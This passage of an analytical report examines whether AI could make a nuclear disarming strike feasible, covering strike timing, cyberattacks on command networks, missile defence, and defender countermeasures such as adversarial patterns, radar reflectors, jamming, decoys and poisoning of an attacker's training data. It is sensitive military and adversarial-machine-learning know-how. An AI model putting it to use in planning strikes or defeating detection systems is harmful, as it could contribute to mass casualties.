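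### Accuracy and fallout

Lieber and Press argue that accuracy also weakens a moral and political restraint on striking first. Destroying a silo used to require a powerful explosion near the ground, which draws up debris and spreads it as radioactive fallout. A weapon accurate enough to explode very close to the silo can destroy it with a much smaller explosion, while still being high enough above the ground to produce little fallout.

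One study used US Defense Department software to compare two attacks on five imaginary hardened sites in North Korea. Ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level would have a more than 95 percent chance of destroying each site, but would kill millions of people across the Korean Peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding in the air would have the same chance of destroying each site and, if the sites were outside cities, would kill about as many Koreans as a conventional operation.

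A leader might therefore find a disarming strike easier to contemplate. But the small weapons in this example are bombs that aircraft must carry to the target. Aircraft take hours to arrive from distant bases, and air defences may detect them. To combine low fallout with a sudden attack on a large country, the attacker would need very accurate missiles with similarly small warheads. Lieber and Press think many countries could now achieve this accuracy.

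### Hitting everything at once

An attacker whose missiles have different flight times can launch them together or have them land together, but not both. Suppose some take 20 minutes and others 35. If they all launch at once, the first explosions come 15 minutes before the last, and the defender can fire its remaining missiles in between. If they all land at once, the slower missiles must leave first, so the defender's satellites can detect the attack 35 minutes before impact rather than 20.

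Submarines can ease this problem by firing from close range. Lieber and Press add that submarine launches are harder to detect than launches of land-based missiles, because they can come from unpredictable places. But the attacker must first move its submarines into position without alarming the defender, and then coordinate them with every other weapon in the strike. Planning software can calculate the launch times, but a late reserve missile or a launcher that the attacker has just lost track of would still disrupt the schedule.

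The defender can use the warning to launch its silo missiles before the attack arrives. Before the United States launches on warning, radar must independently confirm the attack that its infrared satellites have detected. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that the president must give the order at least nine minutes before impact for all the silo missiles to escape. In an attack from Russia's Dombarovsky missile base on the silos around Minot, North Dakota, the president would have 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmation.

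A hypersonic glider would cut that to two minutes, because it flies too low for radar to detect it early. If the ballistic missile takes 31 minutes, which is Fetter and Sankaran's figure for 8,500 kilometres, the timetable looks like this:

| Minutes after launch | Ballistic warhead | Hypersonic glider |
|---|---|---|
| Radar confirms the attack | 8 | 17 |
| Last moment for the president's order | 22 | 19 |
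| Impact | 31 | 28 |

This is the best case for American radar, since other routes would delay confirmation. But Russia would need hundreds of such gliders to threaten most of the 400 American silos. The United States could also accept confirmation from a second satellite system, because the glider's hot surface gives off its own infrared signal.

Even a small chance that the defender launches before the attacking warheads arrive greatly increases the average number of silo-based missiles that escape destruction. Suppose an attack would leave an average of two missiles out of 100 if none were launched first. If there is a 10 percent chance that the defender launches all 100 in time, the average rises to about twelve. The attacker can't reduce this number much by improving its accuracy, because a warhead that hits an empty silo destroys no missile.

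### Confirming the result

Satellites can quickly locate a nuclear explosion and measure its power. The United States has sensors for this on its GPS satellites and on satellites in higher orbits. A computer could then check within seconds whether each warhead exploded close enough to destroy its target silo. But how close it must be depends on how strongly the defender built the silo, which the attacker can only estimate.

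Photographs would help an attacker check whether a silo was destroyed, but the dust from the strike takes about 20 minutes to clear. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to speed up the comparison of satellite and aircraft pictures taken before and after a strike, but this still requires a sensor with a clear view. The attacker may not know for certain that a silo has survived until its missile launches.

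The destruction of a mobile weapon is harder to confirm. An explosion in a forest shows where the warhead landed, but not whether the launcher was still close enough to be destroyed. Satellites cannot photograph the wreck of a submarine destroyed at depth.

Even a quick and correct assessment of which weapons survived the first wave may come too late. If the assessment takes 10 minutes and the attacker's next missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, a surviving crew has 40 minutes to fire. The attacker therefore has to include spare warheads in the first wave, before it knows which targets need them. A later wave is more useful for damage limitation, especially against a country whose surviving forces are slow to receive orders.

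### Disabling the command system

The attacker could tolerate some surviving weapons if their crews never received an order to fire, so it could try to disable the defender's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces.

How long this disruption must last depends on the weapon. In the Minot example, blocking confirmation of the attack for another 14 minutes could keep the silo missiles in the ground under current American rules. A missile submarine can retaliate days later, so the attacker would have to keep it cut off for as long as it remained at sea.

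Backups make disabling a nuclear command network difficult. The American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network has more than 150 separate systems by Lalwani's count, and Saltini and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 200. About ten fixed transmitters send very-low-frequency radio messages to submerged submarines. An enemy could destroy them, but the US Navy's E-6B aircraft can also relay orders. Smaller networks may be more exposed. India and Pakistan concentrate their command centres near their capitals, which raises the concern that a single strike could disable too much of either network.

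AI could help to locate mobile command posts, but some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. These bunkers are protected by depth rather than secrecy, so locating them more precisely would help an attacker little. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattack was the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An AI system could look for software flaws, then help the attacker blind warning sensors or delay orders while missiles were in flight.

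Winter-Levy also gave three reasons to doubt that this would work reliably:

- Nuclear states protect these networks heavily, use different software in different parts and will have AI tools of their own to find and repair flaws.
- The attacker would probably need access to the network long before the strike. If the defender discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that an attack was coming.
- The attacker can't test its malware on the real network, and a simulation can be only as good as its knowledge of a secret system.

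AI may weaken the first obstacle if it helps attackers more than defenders, which is an open question. The third obstacle is harder to overcome because even a clever program must work the first time on equipment its developers have never seen.

Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack appeared to have destroyed the national command. Cutting off the leadership of a country with such arrangements might only delay retaliation.

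### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defence is easier after a disarming strike because fewer warheads are left to intercept. The defence can try to intercept them in three phases of flight. The boost phase, while the rocket is burning, lasts three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Its final descent through the atmosphere takes less than a minute.

The most thorough public assessment of American defences is the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025). It examines an attack by one North Korean intercontinental missile, or by ten in quick succession. It concludes that American defences have little capability against such missiles and will probably remain weak for the next 15 years. The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years, but no system has proved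 effective against realistic intercontinental threats. The report does not cover multiple or manoeuvring warheads, or defence against Russia or China, whose attacks would be harder to stop.

Even a fairly good missile defence quickly becomes less reliable as the number of warheads grows. Suppose each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of success and the defence fires four at every warhead. If their failures are independent, a single warhead has a 6 percent chance of getting through. With ten warheads, the chance that at least one gets through is 48 percent. A convincing decoy makes failure much more likely, because it can fool all four interceptors at once.

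Decoys work best in space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead. AI could compare small differences in how objects move, warm up or reflect radar, and could predict their paths and assign interceptors faster. But developers need examples of a rival's decoys to train such a program. Winter-Levy pointed out that the rival could hide its best decoys, or include misleading ones in missile tests that it knows others are watching.

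Attacking missiles during the boost phase would avoid most decoys, but the interceptors must be close to the launch site. Fetter and Sankaran know of no workable design for boost-phase interception of missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China. Interceptors in orbit could pass over those launch sites, but each is within reach only briefly, so the defence needs a great many to have one nearby when a missile launches. If ten missiles take off together from one place, it needs at least ten nearby. Faster software can detect the launch seconds sooner, but an interceptor that is too far away still can't reach the missiles in time.

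#### Golden Dome

The United States is attempting this as part of Golden Dome, a missile defence programme that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. Trump wanted protection against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower priority of stopping attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on national leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage would connect existing defences by 2028, and a second, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

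Much of Golden Dome's testing so far has been of software. Its first large tests checked the command system and its links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Software is also where AI could contribute soonest.

The hardware is less advanced. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) notes that the orbiting constellation does not yet exist. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests of sensor links, propulsion and other components by August 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The ground-based Next Generation Interceptor has passed two tests after motor problems delayed it by 18 months, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026).

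Cost may decide how much of the system the United States ever builds. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system able to do everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that Congress was unlikely to approve an extra $18 billion Trump had requested for 2027. A former defence official doubts that the programme will outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

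The narrower aim could still matter to a country that fears a disarming strike. If only five or ten of its missiles survived, its retaliation might be no larger than the "rogue" attack that the first stage is supposed to stop. But the surviving weapons could include some that avoid these defences. Hypersonic gliders fly at 40 to 50 kilometres, too low for the American interceptors that protect large areas, which can't engage anything below 100 kilometres. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would carry its warhead across the ocean underwater.

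## How can the defender use AI to break the attacker's links?

A state that expects an attacker to hunt its weapons can interfere with every link of the kill chain. Most of the methods are older than computers, but AI makes them more realistic and lets the defender use them on a larger scale. The attacker's reliance on recognition software also gives the defender a new target for deception. These methods help protect mobile launchers most, because silos can't be hidden and submarines are already well hidden.

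### Find: camouflage and unpredictable movement

Each kind of sensor has its own countermeasures. Fetter and Sankaran list camouflage and changes of appearance against cameras, and radar-absorbing materials against radar. Crews can counter satellites that detect radio signals by sending very short bursts, or by using telephone lines and lasers instead. Doing all of this at once is difficult with a vehicle 20 metres long.

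The defender can also leave the launcher visible to satellites but disguise it as something else, a method Fetter and Sankaran call anti-simulation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launch vehicle looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran judge that no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite pictures.

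If anti-simulation makes a launcher look exactly like a lorry, the detector is equally likely to raise an alarm for either, so an alarm doesn't change the odds that a vehicle is a launcher. In the earlier example, each alarm multiplied those odds by 990. Better software can't help, because the picture contains no difference for it to learn. However, the missile has to fit inside the lorry, which rules out most existing launchers, and the launcher's guards and support vehicles have to look ordinary too.

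Predictable habits can also make launchers easier to find. If a crew uses 50 hiding places equally often, an attacker who checks one of them has a 2 percent chance of finding the launcher, but that rises to 30 percent if the crew spends 30 percent of its nights at the most convenient place and the attacker checks there. People are bad at behaving randomly, but software can choose routes and hiding places at random while allowing for weak bridges, fuel and satellite passes. The defender can also run pattern-finding software on its complete records of its own movements, and change the schedule until the software can no longer predict them.

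In a 2023 seminar abstract, MacDonald argued that existing research had implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly, and had therefore vastly underestimated how hard the launchers are to track. But a good habit such as moving on a random schedule sends launchers along poor roads to inconvenient places, and leaders who want close control over nuclear weapons may not accept it.

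### Fooling recognition software

Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make a program misread it, even if a person would notice nothing odd. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. To make one, a researcher calculates whether slightly lightening or darkening each pixel would lower the program's score for, say, "vehicle", then changes the pixels accordingly and repeats the process many times. A pattern printed for use on a real vehicle must use colours that a printer can produce and work from many angles and in different light.

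Researchers can test such patterns digitally, by altering an image file, or physically, by putting a real object in front of a sensor. Physical tests are better evidence because printing, sunlight and distance can spoil a pattern.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, did both. They designed patterns to hide cars from YOLOv3, an older detection program they had trained on overhead pictures. In the digital test, a pattern pasted onto car roofs cut the program's mean average precision from 56 to 6. Mean average precision is a standard score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms. A random pattern cut the score to 20, so much of the effect came from covering part of the roof.

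For the physical test, Woo and Lee printed the patterns as posters of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and filmed three cars from 40 to 60 metres above the ground. In a side street, the roof posters reduced the program's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. In a car park, they reduced it to between 21 and 75 percent. Patterned strips laid around the car had reduced confidence the most in the digital test, to 14 percent of normal, but on the real street they reduced it to between 43 and 75 percent.

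Such a reduction hides a car only if it pushes the program's confidence score below the level at which the operators set the alarm. If the program normally gives a car a score of 90 percent and the alarm is set at 50 percent, a fall to a third of the normal score hides the car, but a fall to three quarters doesn't.

The posters would be almost useless against a satellite. In an image with half-metre pixels, a poster would cover about four pixels, too few to show the pattern. A whole launcher would cover about 240, so the defender would need to paint most of the vehicle in coarse blocks, and a pattern that works at one resolution may fail at another.

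Metal can fool radar, though paint can't. A corner reflector, made of flat plates joined at right angles, sends a radar pulse straight back and appears as a bright spot. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated placing such reflectors on and around military vehicles to make a program misidentify the vehicles. Four reflectors in calculated positions fooled it 69 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when the positions were random. Eight well-placed reflectors fooled it 82 percent of the time.

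Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on radar imaging. Their reflectors also have to stay in exact positions relative to the vehicle, so a crew would have to realign them after each move. The reflectors add bright spots to the image, so they may draw attention to the vehicle even while hiding what it is. They would therefore be more useful against the fix link than the find link.

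The defender also has to design its disguise without seeing the attacker's software. Woo and Lee assumed complete knowledge of the program they were trying to fool. Fetter and Sankaran argue that the defender doesn't need such knowledge, because a pattern that fools one program often fools others, and the defender can practise on a substitute it builds itself. Simulations by Lemeire and colleagues partly support this. Reflector positions calculated for one program fooled a different one 77 percent of the time, but positions calculated for several other programs worked less well when tested on programs they weren't designed for.

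### Fix: decoys

With 100 launchers and 900 perfect decoys, the attacker sees 1,000 possible targets and has to aim at all of them. If the decoys are imperfect, a classifier (a program that sorts objects into categories) can shorten the list. One that flags 90 percent of the launchers and 20 percent of the decoys would cut the list to 270 targets, 90 launchers and 180 decoys, but miss 10 launchers.

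At a dozen warheads for each launcher on a single road, attacking all 1,000 targets would take 12,000 warheads, more than twice the American arsenal. Attacking only the 270 that the classifier flags would take 3,240, which the arsenal could supply. But the 10 launchers it misses would survive even if every warhead worked, and the chance that the classifier flags all 100 launchers is about 1 in 38,000.

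The next table adds a second classifier that uses a different sensor, is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes.

| How the attacker chooses targets | Launchers listed | Decoys listed | Total targets | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at everything | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0 |
| One classifier | 90 | 180 | 270 | 10 |
| Both classifiers must agree | 81 | 36 | 117 | 19 |
| Either classifier is enough | 99 | 324 | 423 | 1 |
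| One classifier, but a disguise cuts the share of launchers it flags to 60% | 60 | 180 | 240 | 40 |

With a second sensor, an attacker that accepts an alarm from either classifier misses only one launcher on average and still has fewer than half as many targets as it would without any software. This makes an attacker with several kinds of sensor hard to fool. An inflatable dummy may look right in a photograph but produce the wrong radar echo. Metal reflectors can correct the echo, but the dummy still won't have a warm engine or leave the tyre marks of a heavy vehicle.

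Doubling the number of decoys to 1,800 would add 180 false targets to the single classifier's list, and so would improving the existing decoys until the classifier flagged 40 percent of them. In both cases the classifier would still miss only 10 launchers, whereas disguising the launchers would make it miss more.

Decoys matter most when the attacker is short of warheads. If the attacker can spare 1,000 warheads for the launchers and uses a dozen per target, it can attack 83 of the 270 targets. Only a third of those 83 would be real launchers, so about 72 of the 100 launchers would survive. Without decoys, the attacker could destroy 83 launchers with the same warheads, leaving 17.

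Decoys also have to behave realistically for as long as someone is watching. Real launchers move, need fuel and travel with other vehicles, so a dummy that stays in one clearing for a week will look suspicious. If each decoy had a 5 percent chance per day of being detected as a fake, about 630 of the 900 would still be convincing after a week, but only about 190 after a month. The defender might therefore do better to keep most of its decoys in storage until a crisis. It can also make some real launchers behave like badly run decoys so that the attacker dismisses them as fakes.

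AI helps here mainly by coordinating the dummies. Software could give each one a plausible route and timetable and generate radio traffic that matches its movements. Cheap false transmitters would be more convincing if satellite images also showed a vehicle in the same place.

### Track: jamming

Satellite radar is expensive but relatively easy to jam, because its pulse has to reach the ground and return, weakening in both directions, while a jammer's signal makes only one trip. A small transmitter on the ground can therefore drown out the echoes from its surroundings. Jamming also shows the attacker roughly where the jammer is, so the defender also needs to jam many places that contain no launchers.

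A subtler jammer would change the radar picture without obviously spoiling it. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, simulated this by darkening parts of ships in radar pictures, as if a jammer had cancelled some of each ship's echo. A detection program still found most of the ships, but the share it missed rose from 4 to 41 percent, and false alarms rose from about one in every 23 pictures to one per picture. The test was purely digital, and a real jammer would have to match the radar's signal very precisely while the satellite passed overhead.

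Even occasional interference can make tracking fail. In the earlier example of 96 handovers a day, cutting the reliability of each from 99 to 90 percent would reduce the chance of following one launcher all day from 38 percent to about 1 in 25,000.

Jamming also gives crews time to move. If a radar satellite passes every three minutes, jamming three in a row would leave a launcher unobserved for 12 minutes. It could travel 8 kilometres in that time, making the area it could be in 16 times as large as without jamming. AI could identify what each radar is doing from its signal and choose a response within a fraction of a second. With hundreds of satellites overhead, it could also work out which few passes are worth jamming.

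MacDonald found that several countermeasures to radar tracking were cheap or already available, whereas the tracking system itself would cost a few hundred billion dollars. Such countermeasures could be decisive because, as the Stanton Foundation's sample proposal explains, only radar can watch large areas at night and through cloud. The proposal names jammers and simple physical decoys as likely to defeat tracking outright, but leaves their cost and availability for further study.

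This is the best-supported argument for the defender, but it concerns tracking launchers by radar over long periods. An attacker that needs to locate them only once, on the day of the strike, can use sources that radar jammers don't affect, or wait for the jammers to break down or run out of power.

### Target and engage: cyber operations and corrupted data

A launcher's reported position is useful only if it reaches the planners correctly and in time. Every satellite network depends on equipment and software on the ground, which may be easier to interfere with than the satellites themselves. Fetter and Sankaran describe the laser links between Starlink satellites as jam-proof. But shortly before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled modems that connected users to a satellite network run by the American company Viasat.

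Air forces have also fed false information to an opponent's operators. Fetter and Sankaran describe an American unit that entered Serbia's air defence network in the 1990s and misdirected it. In 2007, Israel reportedly disrupted the link between Syrian radars and their operators' screens while its aircraft bombed an unfinished reactor. In both cases, the attacker deceived the defender. A nuclear defender could try the reverse, by changing the reports of its launchers' positions that reach the attacker, or by delaying those reports until they were out of date. A delay may be harder to notice than a loss of data, and in ten minutes a launcher can travel almost 7 kilometres.

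AI may make such an operation cheaper by finding flaws in systems that engineers had considered secure. Fetter and Sankaran report that the US Defense Department discovered such a flaw in its own nuclear forces in the 1990s, an electronic back door through which an unauthorised person could have sent launch orders to missile submarines. The defender's digital links, like the attacker's, can therefore fail unexpectedly.

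A defender can't rely on such an operation to work. The Viasat attack didn't stop Ukraine from organising its defence, and none of the more than 100 later cyberattacks on satellite systems in that war was as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran infer that these attacks may work only once, against an opponent that isn't expecting them.

The defender can also corrupt the examples that the attacker's software learns from, which researchers call data poisoning. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes three versions. Untargeted poisoning makes a program less accurate in general. Targeted poisoning makes it misread particular objects while performing normally on everything else. A backdoor makes it misread any picture that contains a chosen mark. The last two are harder to notice because the program still passes ordinary tests.

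A nuclear defender might not need to hack into anything to corrupt the attacker's training data, because many of the training pictures show the defender's own bases and exercises. The defender could paint a pale stripe on every launcher in peacetime and remove the stripes in a crisis. If the attacker's program had learned to rely on the stripes, it would miss launchers. The defender could also park dummies in its garrisons for years, so that the attacker's analysts would label them as launchers.

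*Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the usual precautions as checking training data, looking for anomalies and using training methods that tolerate some bad examples. Checking is difficult when the true answer is a military secret. But developers can also generate pictures with varied paint and surroundings, which would teach the program to ignore the stripe. The defender wouldn't know whether the developers had done this.

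### Assess: faked and hidden damage

Armies have long lit fires beside undamaged equipment so that it looks destroyed, or covered wrecks so that they look intact. Both tricks could help the defender between the first and second waves of a strike. Suppose that 20 launchers survive the first wave and the attacker has 20 warheads left, each with a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. If the attacker sends one warhead to each launcher, 10 launchers survive on average. If 10 of the launchers look destroyed, the attacker will probably send two warheads to each of the other 10. On average, that would destroy 7.5 launchers and leave 12.5.

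AI could add convincing false evidence, such as fake radio messages in which a unit reports its losses, or altered pictures inserted into the attacker's data. It can do little about the sensors that detect nuclear explosions, which would still show where each warhead landed. Deception at this link may save some weapons after deterrence has failed, but it won't deter an attacker that doesn't expect it.

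### Geist's argument that AI favours deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, makes the most general case for the defender in the book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist argues that more data and computing power will not make hidden nuclear forces visible. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

The attacker's data may be wrong because sensors fail, agents lie, and the defender plants false reports. The attacker therefore needs a theory about which data to ignore, and it can't get that theory from the same doubtful data. If the theory is wrong, collecting more information may make the attacker more confident in a mistake.

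The other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly the work a problem requires increases as the problem grows. Many arrangements of vehicles could explain the same sensor readings. There are about 3.6 million ways to match ten vehicles in one picture with ten in the next, and more than two billion billion ways to match twenty. Fast, exact methods can match two pictures without trying every possibility, but no known method is both exact and fast in every case for three or more. Geist argues that a complete view of the battlefield requires solving problems of this kind, whose difficulty can grow faster than computing power.

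Lin admires the argument but points out two limits. The results from complexity theory concern the worst case, and the situations commanders face may be much easier. Programs can also find approximate answers with far less computing.

These objections are strong for conventional war, where a commander who can locate 95 of 100 vehicles is doing extremely well. They are weaker for a disarming strike, because the five missing vehicles could be launchers. A defender can also try to create difficult cases, for example by making launchers and decoys cross paths under a bridge. But complexity theory can't show that any particular hunt would be too hard, so Geist's point about unreliable data is the stronger of the two.

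Geist also expects AI to improve deception. Geist's book calls the result "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025) describes as systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. By contrast, Bracken and Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, think that combining many sensors with AI could expose mobile missiles. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that the approach of superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

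The disagreement depends largely on whether an attacker can detect errors in one kind of sensor by checking it against others. If the defender can fool cameras, radar and radio receivers only separately, the attacker can expose many of the deceptions by comparing the data. But if the defender can show all of them a consistent false picture, combining them will make the attacker more confident in a false conclusion. The public experiments of 2025 and 2026 described here each tested only one kind of sensor, so they don't settle the disagreement.

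### Who adapts faster?

Defenders have countered some new threats but were slow to counter others. Lin notes that when radar exposed bombers, air forces responded with jamming, low flight and chaff (clouds of metal strips that reflect radar). When missile defences appeared, countries put several warheads on each missile. But Soviet submarines remained vulnerable to long-range listening for years. According to the Stanton Foundation's sample proposal, ways to make submarines quieter already existed, such as damping the vibration of their motors, but they were difficult to install. How quickly a defender adapts therefore depends on what it has to change. It can change a route in an afternoon, but replacing a fleet of launchers takes many years.

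Software gives the attacker an advantage in speed, because once the attacker learns what distinguishes a decoy, it can retrain its program and send the new version to every analyst within days. If one factory made all 900 decoys, they may all share the same flaw. If the attacker found that flaw, all the decoys would stop working at once, and the defender might not realise it.

However, the attacker can't correct its program until it discovers that the program is wrong. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and accidentally confused the American Patriot missile defence system. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the system needed eleven software changes before it worked against them. Engineers could make those changes because the missiles kept coming, but an attacker planning a disarming strike would get no such practice. A program trained on known tricks may also recognise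 them very well and still fail against a new one. Fetter and Sankaran cite research from 2020 that defeated 13 recently proposed defences against adversarial examples, and conclude that neither side has found a method that always works.

The United States now has its own reasons to study concealment. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) argues that countering Chinese surveillance may be crucial to the survival of American army and marine missile launchers. Those launchers are not nuclear, but learning to hide them also teaches American forces what makes other vehicles detectable.

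All these countermeasures take time. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the argument for them assumes AI won't advance too quickly for the defender to respond. Winter-Levy accepted that temporary windows of vulnerability could open. A defender that already has several kinds of decoy and disguise in storage would be safer during such a window than one that still had to invent them.

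#### Can the defender know that its deception works?

The defender can test its countermeasures more easily than the attacker can test its methods of detection. It knows where its launchers are, so it can photograph them with its own satellites, run recognition software on the pictures and count the software's mistakes. Lin considers this an important advantage, and says Geist expects AI to be most useful for developing such countermeasures.

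But the defender is testing its disguises against a substitute for the attacker's satellites and software. It may not know the resolution of the attacker's best satellite or what data the attacker's software was trained on. A disguise that hides 40 percent of launchers from the defender's own software might hide 60 percent from the attacker's, or none. Spies could reduce this uncertainty, though an attacker that knew about them could let them report that a failed disguise was working.

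The defender can deter a strike without being certain that its deception works, as long as the attacker can't rule out being deceived. The danger is an overconfident attacker. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles that was right only 25 percent of the time when the viewing angle and target changed, but reported a 90 percent success rate. A leader who trusted such a program might order a strike that left most of the launchers intact.

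Decoys kept completely secret could therefore protect the weapons but fail to prevent the war. The defender needs to let its opponent know that it has good decoys, perhaps by showing a few of them, without revealing which vehicles in the field are real.

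## What have real hunts for missiles and bombers shown?

No country has attempted a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed opponent. The closest evidence comes from peacetime tracking of nuclear forces and from conventional attacks on missiles and bombers.

### Tracking Soviet submarines and missiles

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) use declassified documents and officials' recollections to argue that second-strike forces have been much more vulnerable than most strategists believed. Their main evidence is the American effort during the Cold War to follow Soviet submarines and mobile missiles so that the United States could destroy them at the start of a war. No war came, so the evidence covers only the find, fix and track links of the kill chain.

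Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to sail into the Atlantic to threaten American cities. On the way they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy listened for them with a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS. The network used a deep layer of the ocean where sound travels unusually far. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. It bends back towards the depth where it travels slowest, so a submarine's noise could stay in that layer for hundreds of kilometres.

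SOSUS gave only a rough position, but that was enough to send a quiet American attack submarine to the right area. The submarine could then follow its target, sometimes for a whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the target again. American submarines followed so closely that they collided with Soviet submarines at least three times in 1970.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from Soviet home waters. These submarines no longer had to pass the microphones, and sound did not travel as far in the shallow waters where they patrolled. The US Navy responded by towing long microphone arrays behind ships, placing temporary sensors on the seabed, and stationing submarines near Soviet ports. It also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which revealed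 when and how the submarines patrolled.

Admiral Jeremiah's "body count" remark concerns the 1980s, after this change. It is the most striking evidence Long and Green offer, but it shows only how confident one commander was. He claimed only that the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet force, which may fall well short of destroying it.

Mobile missiles were a newer problem. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its SS-25 road-mobile missile, President Ronald Reagan ordered an urgent programme to find ways to target such weapons. According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Destroying that share of 100 launchers would leave 25 to 50, so the goal suited damage limitation rather than a disarming strike.

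Long and Green explain how intercepted messages could have helped. An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, all of which might use the radio. Satellites alone could trace a signal only to an area several kilometres across, but the content of a message could give a more precise location. If a crew reported reaching a numbered site, analysts who had learned from earlier patrols where that site was would know the launcher's position. This would have required years of watching peacetime patrols and, if the messages were encrypted, breaking Soviet codes.

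The results are still secret. Censors blacked out the two pages on the subject in the NSA history. Long and Green infer some success from indirect evidence, such as press reports that intercepts had revealed the positions of Soviet missiles carried on trains. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time. Their case is strong for the early submarines but much weaker for mobile missiles.

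### The Scud hunt of 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain from mobile launchers. The missiles were too inaccurate to have much military value, but the American-led coalition feared that Israel would retaliate and that Arab members would then leave the coalition. The coalition hunted the launchers largely to keep Israel out of the war.

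*Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) describes how strike aircraft circled over suspected launch areas while British and American commandos searched about 75,000 square kilometres of desert. American intelligence estimated that Iraq had 36 mobile launchers, a figure that was probably too low, according to a later Pentagon study. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* reports that allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets.

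Coalition aircraft reported striking about 100 mobile launchers. Most, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like launchers to the sensors, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*. After the war, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq still had 19 launchers, by one count.

The hunt failed mainly at the fix link. Pilots circling over the desert sighted mobile launchers 42 times but got a good enough fix to release a weapon only eight times. On radar and infrared sensors, a launcher looked almost the same as a truck. Even if every other link had been perfect, these patrols could have destroyed at most 19 percent of the launchers they saw.

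The engage link was also slow. After a commando team found a target, at least 50 minutes passed before an aircraft dropped a bomb. In that time, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 33 kilometres. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour.

Iraq's launches fell from 4.7 a day in the first week to 1.5 a day afterwards, though they rose again in the last week. The hunt may have caused some of the fall by forcing crews to keep moving. But Iraq fired at roughly the same rate from the south, where the commandos weren't operating, so the ground search probably added little. Coalition aircraft had no confirmed launcher kills, but Israel stayed out of the war, which was a political success for the coalition.

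Long and Green argue that the Scud hunt is a misleading guide to a hunt for nuclear missiles. The coalition had not mapped Iraq's launch sites or hiding places before the war. Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. A Scud launcher is also less than half the weight of an SS-25. Pilots had little reason to take great risks against such a poor weapon, and they were using conventional bombs. A nuclear missile could arrive sooner than an aircraft and destroy a launcher whose position the attacker knew only roughly.

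These are good reasons not to treat 1991 as typical. But a nuclear state could copy Iraq's radio silence if it were willing to retaliate slowly. Long and Green reply that isolated crews would be hard to control and that a slow response would give the attacker more time to search.

### Agents and smuggled drones in 2025

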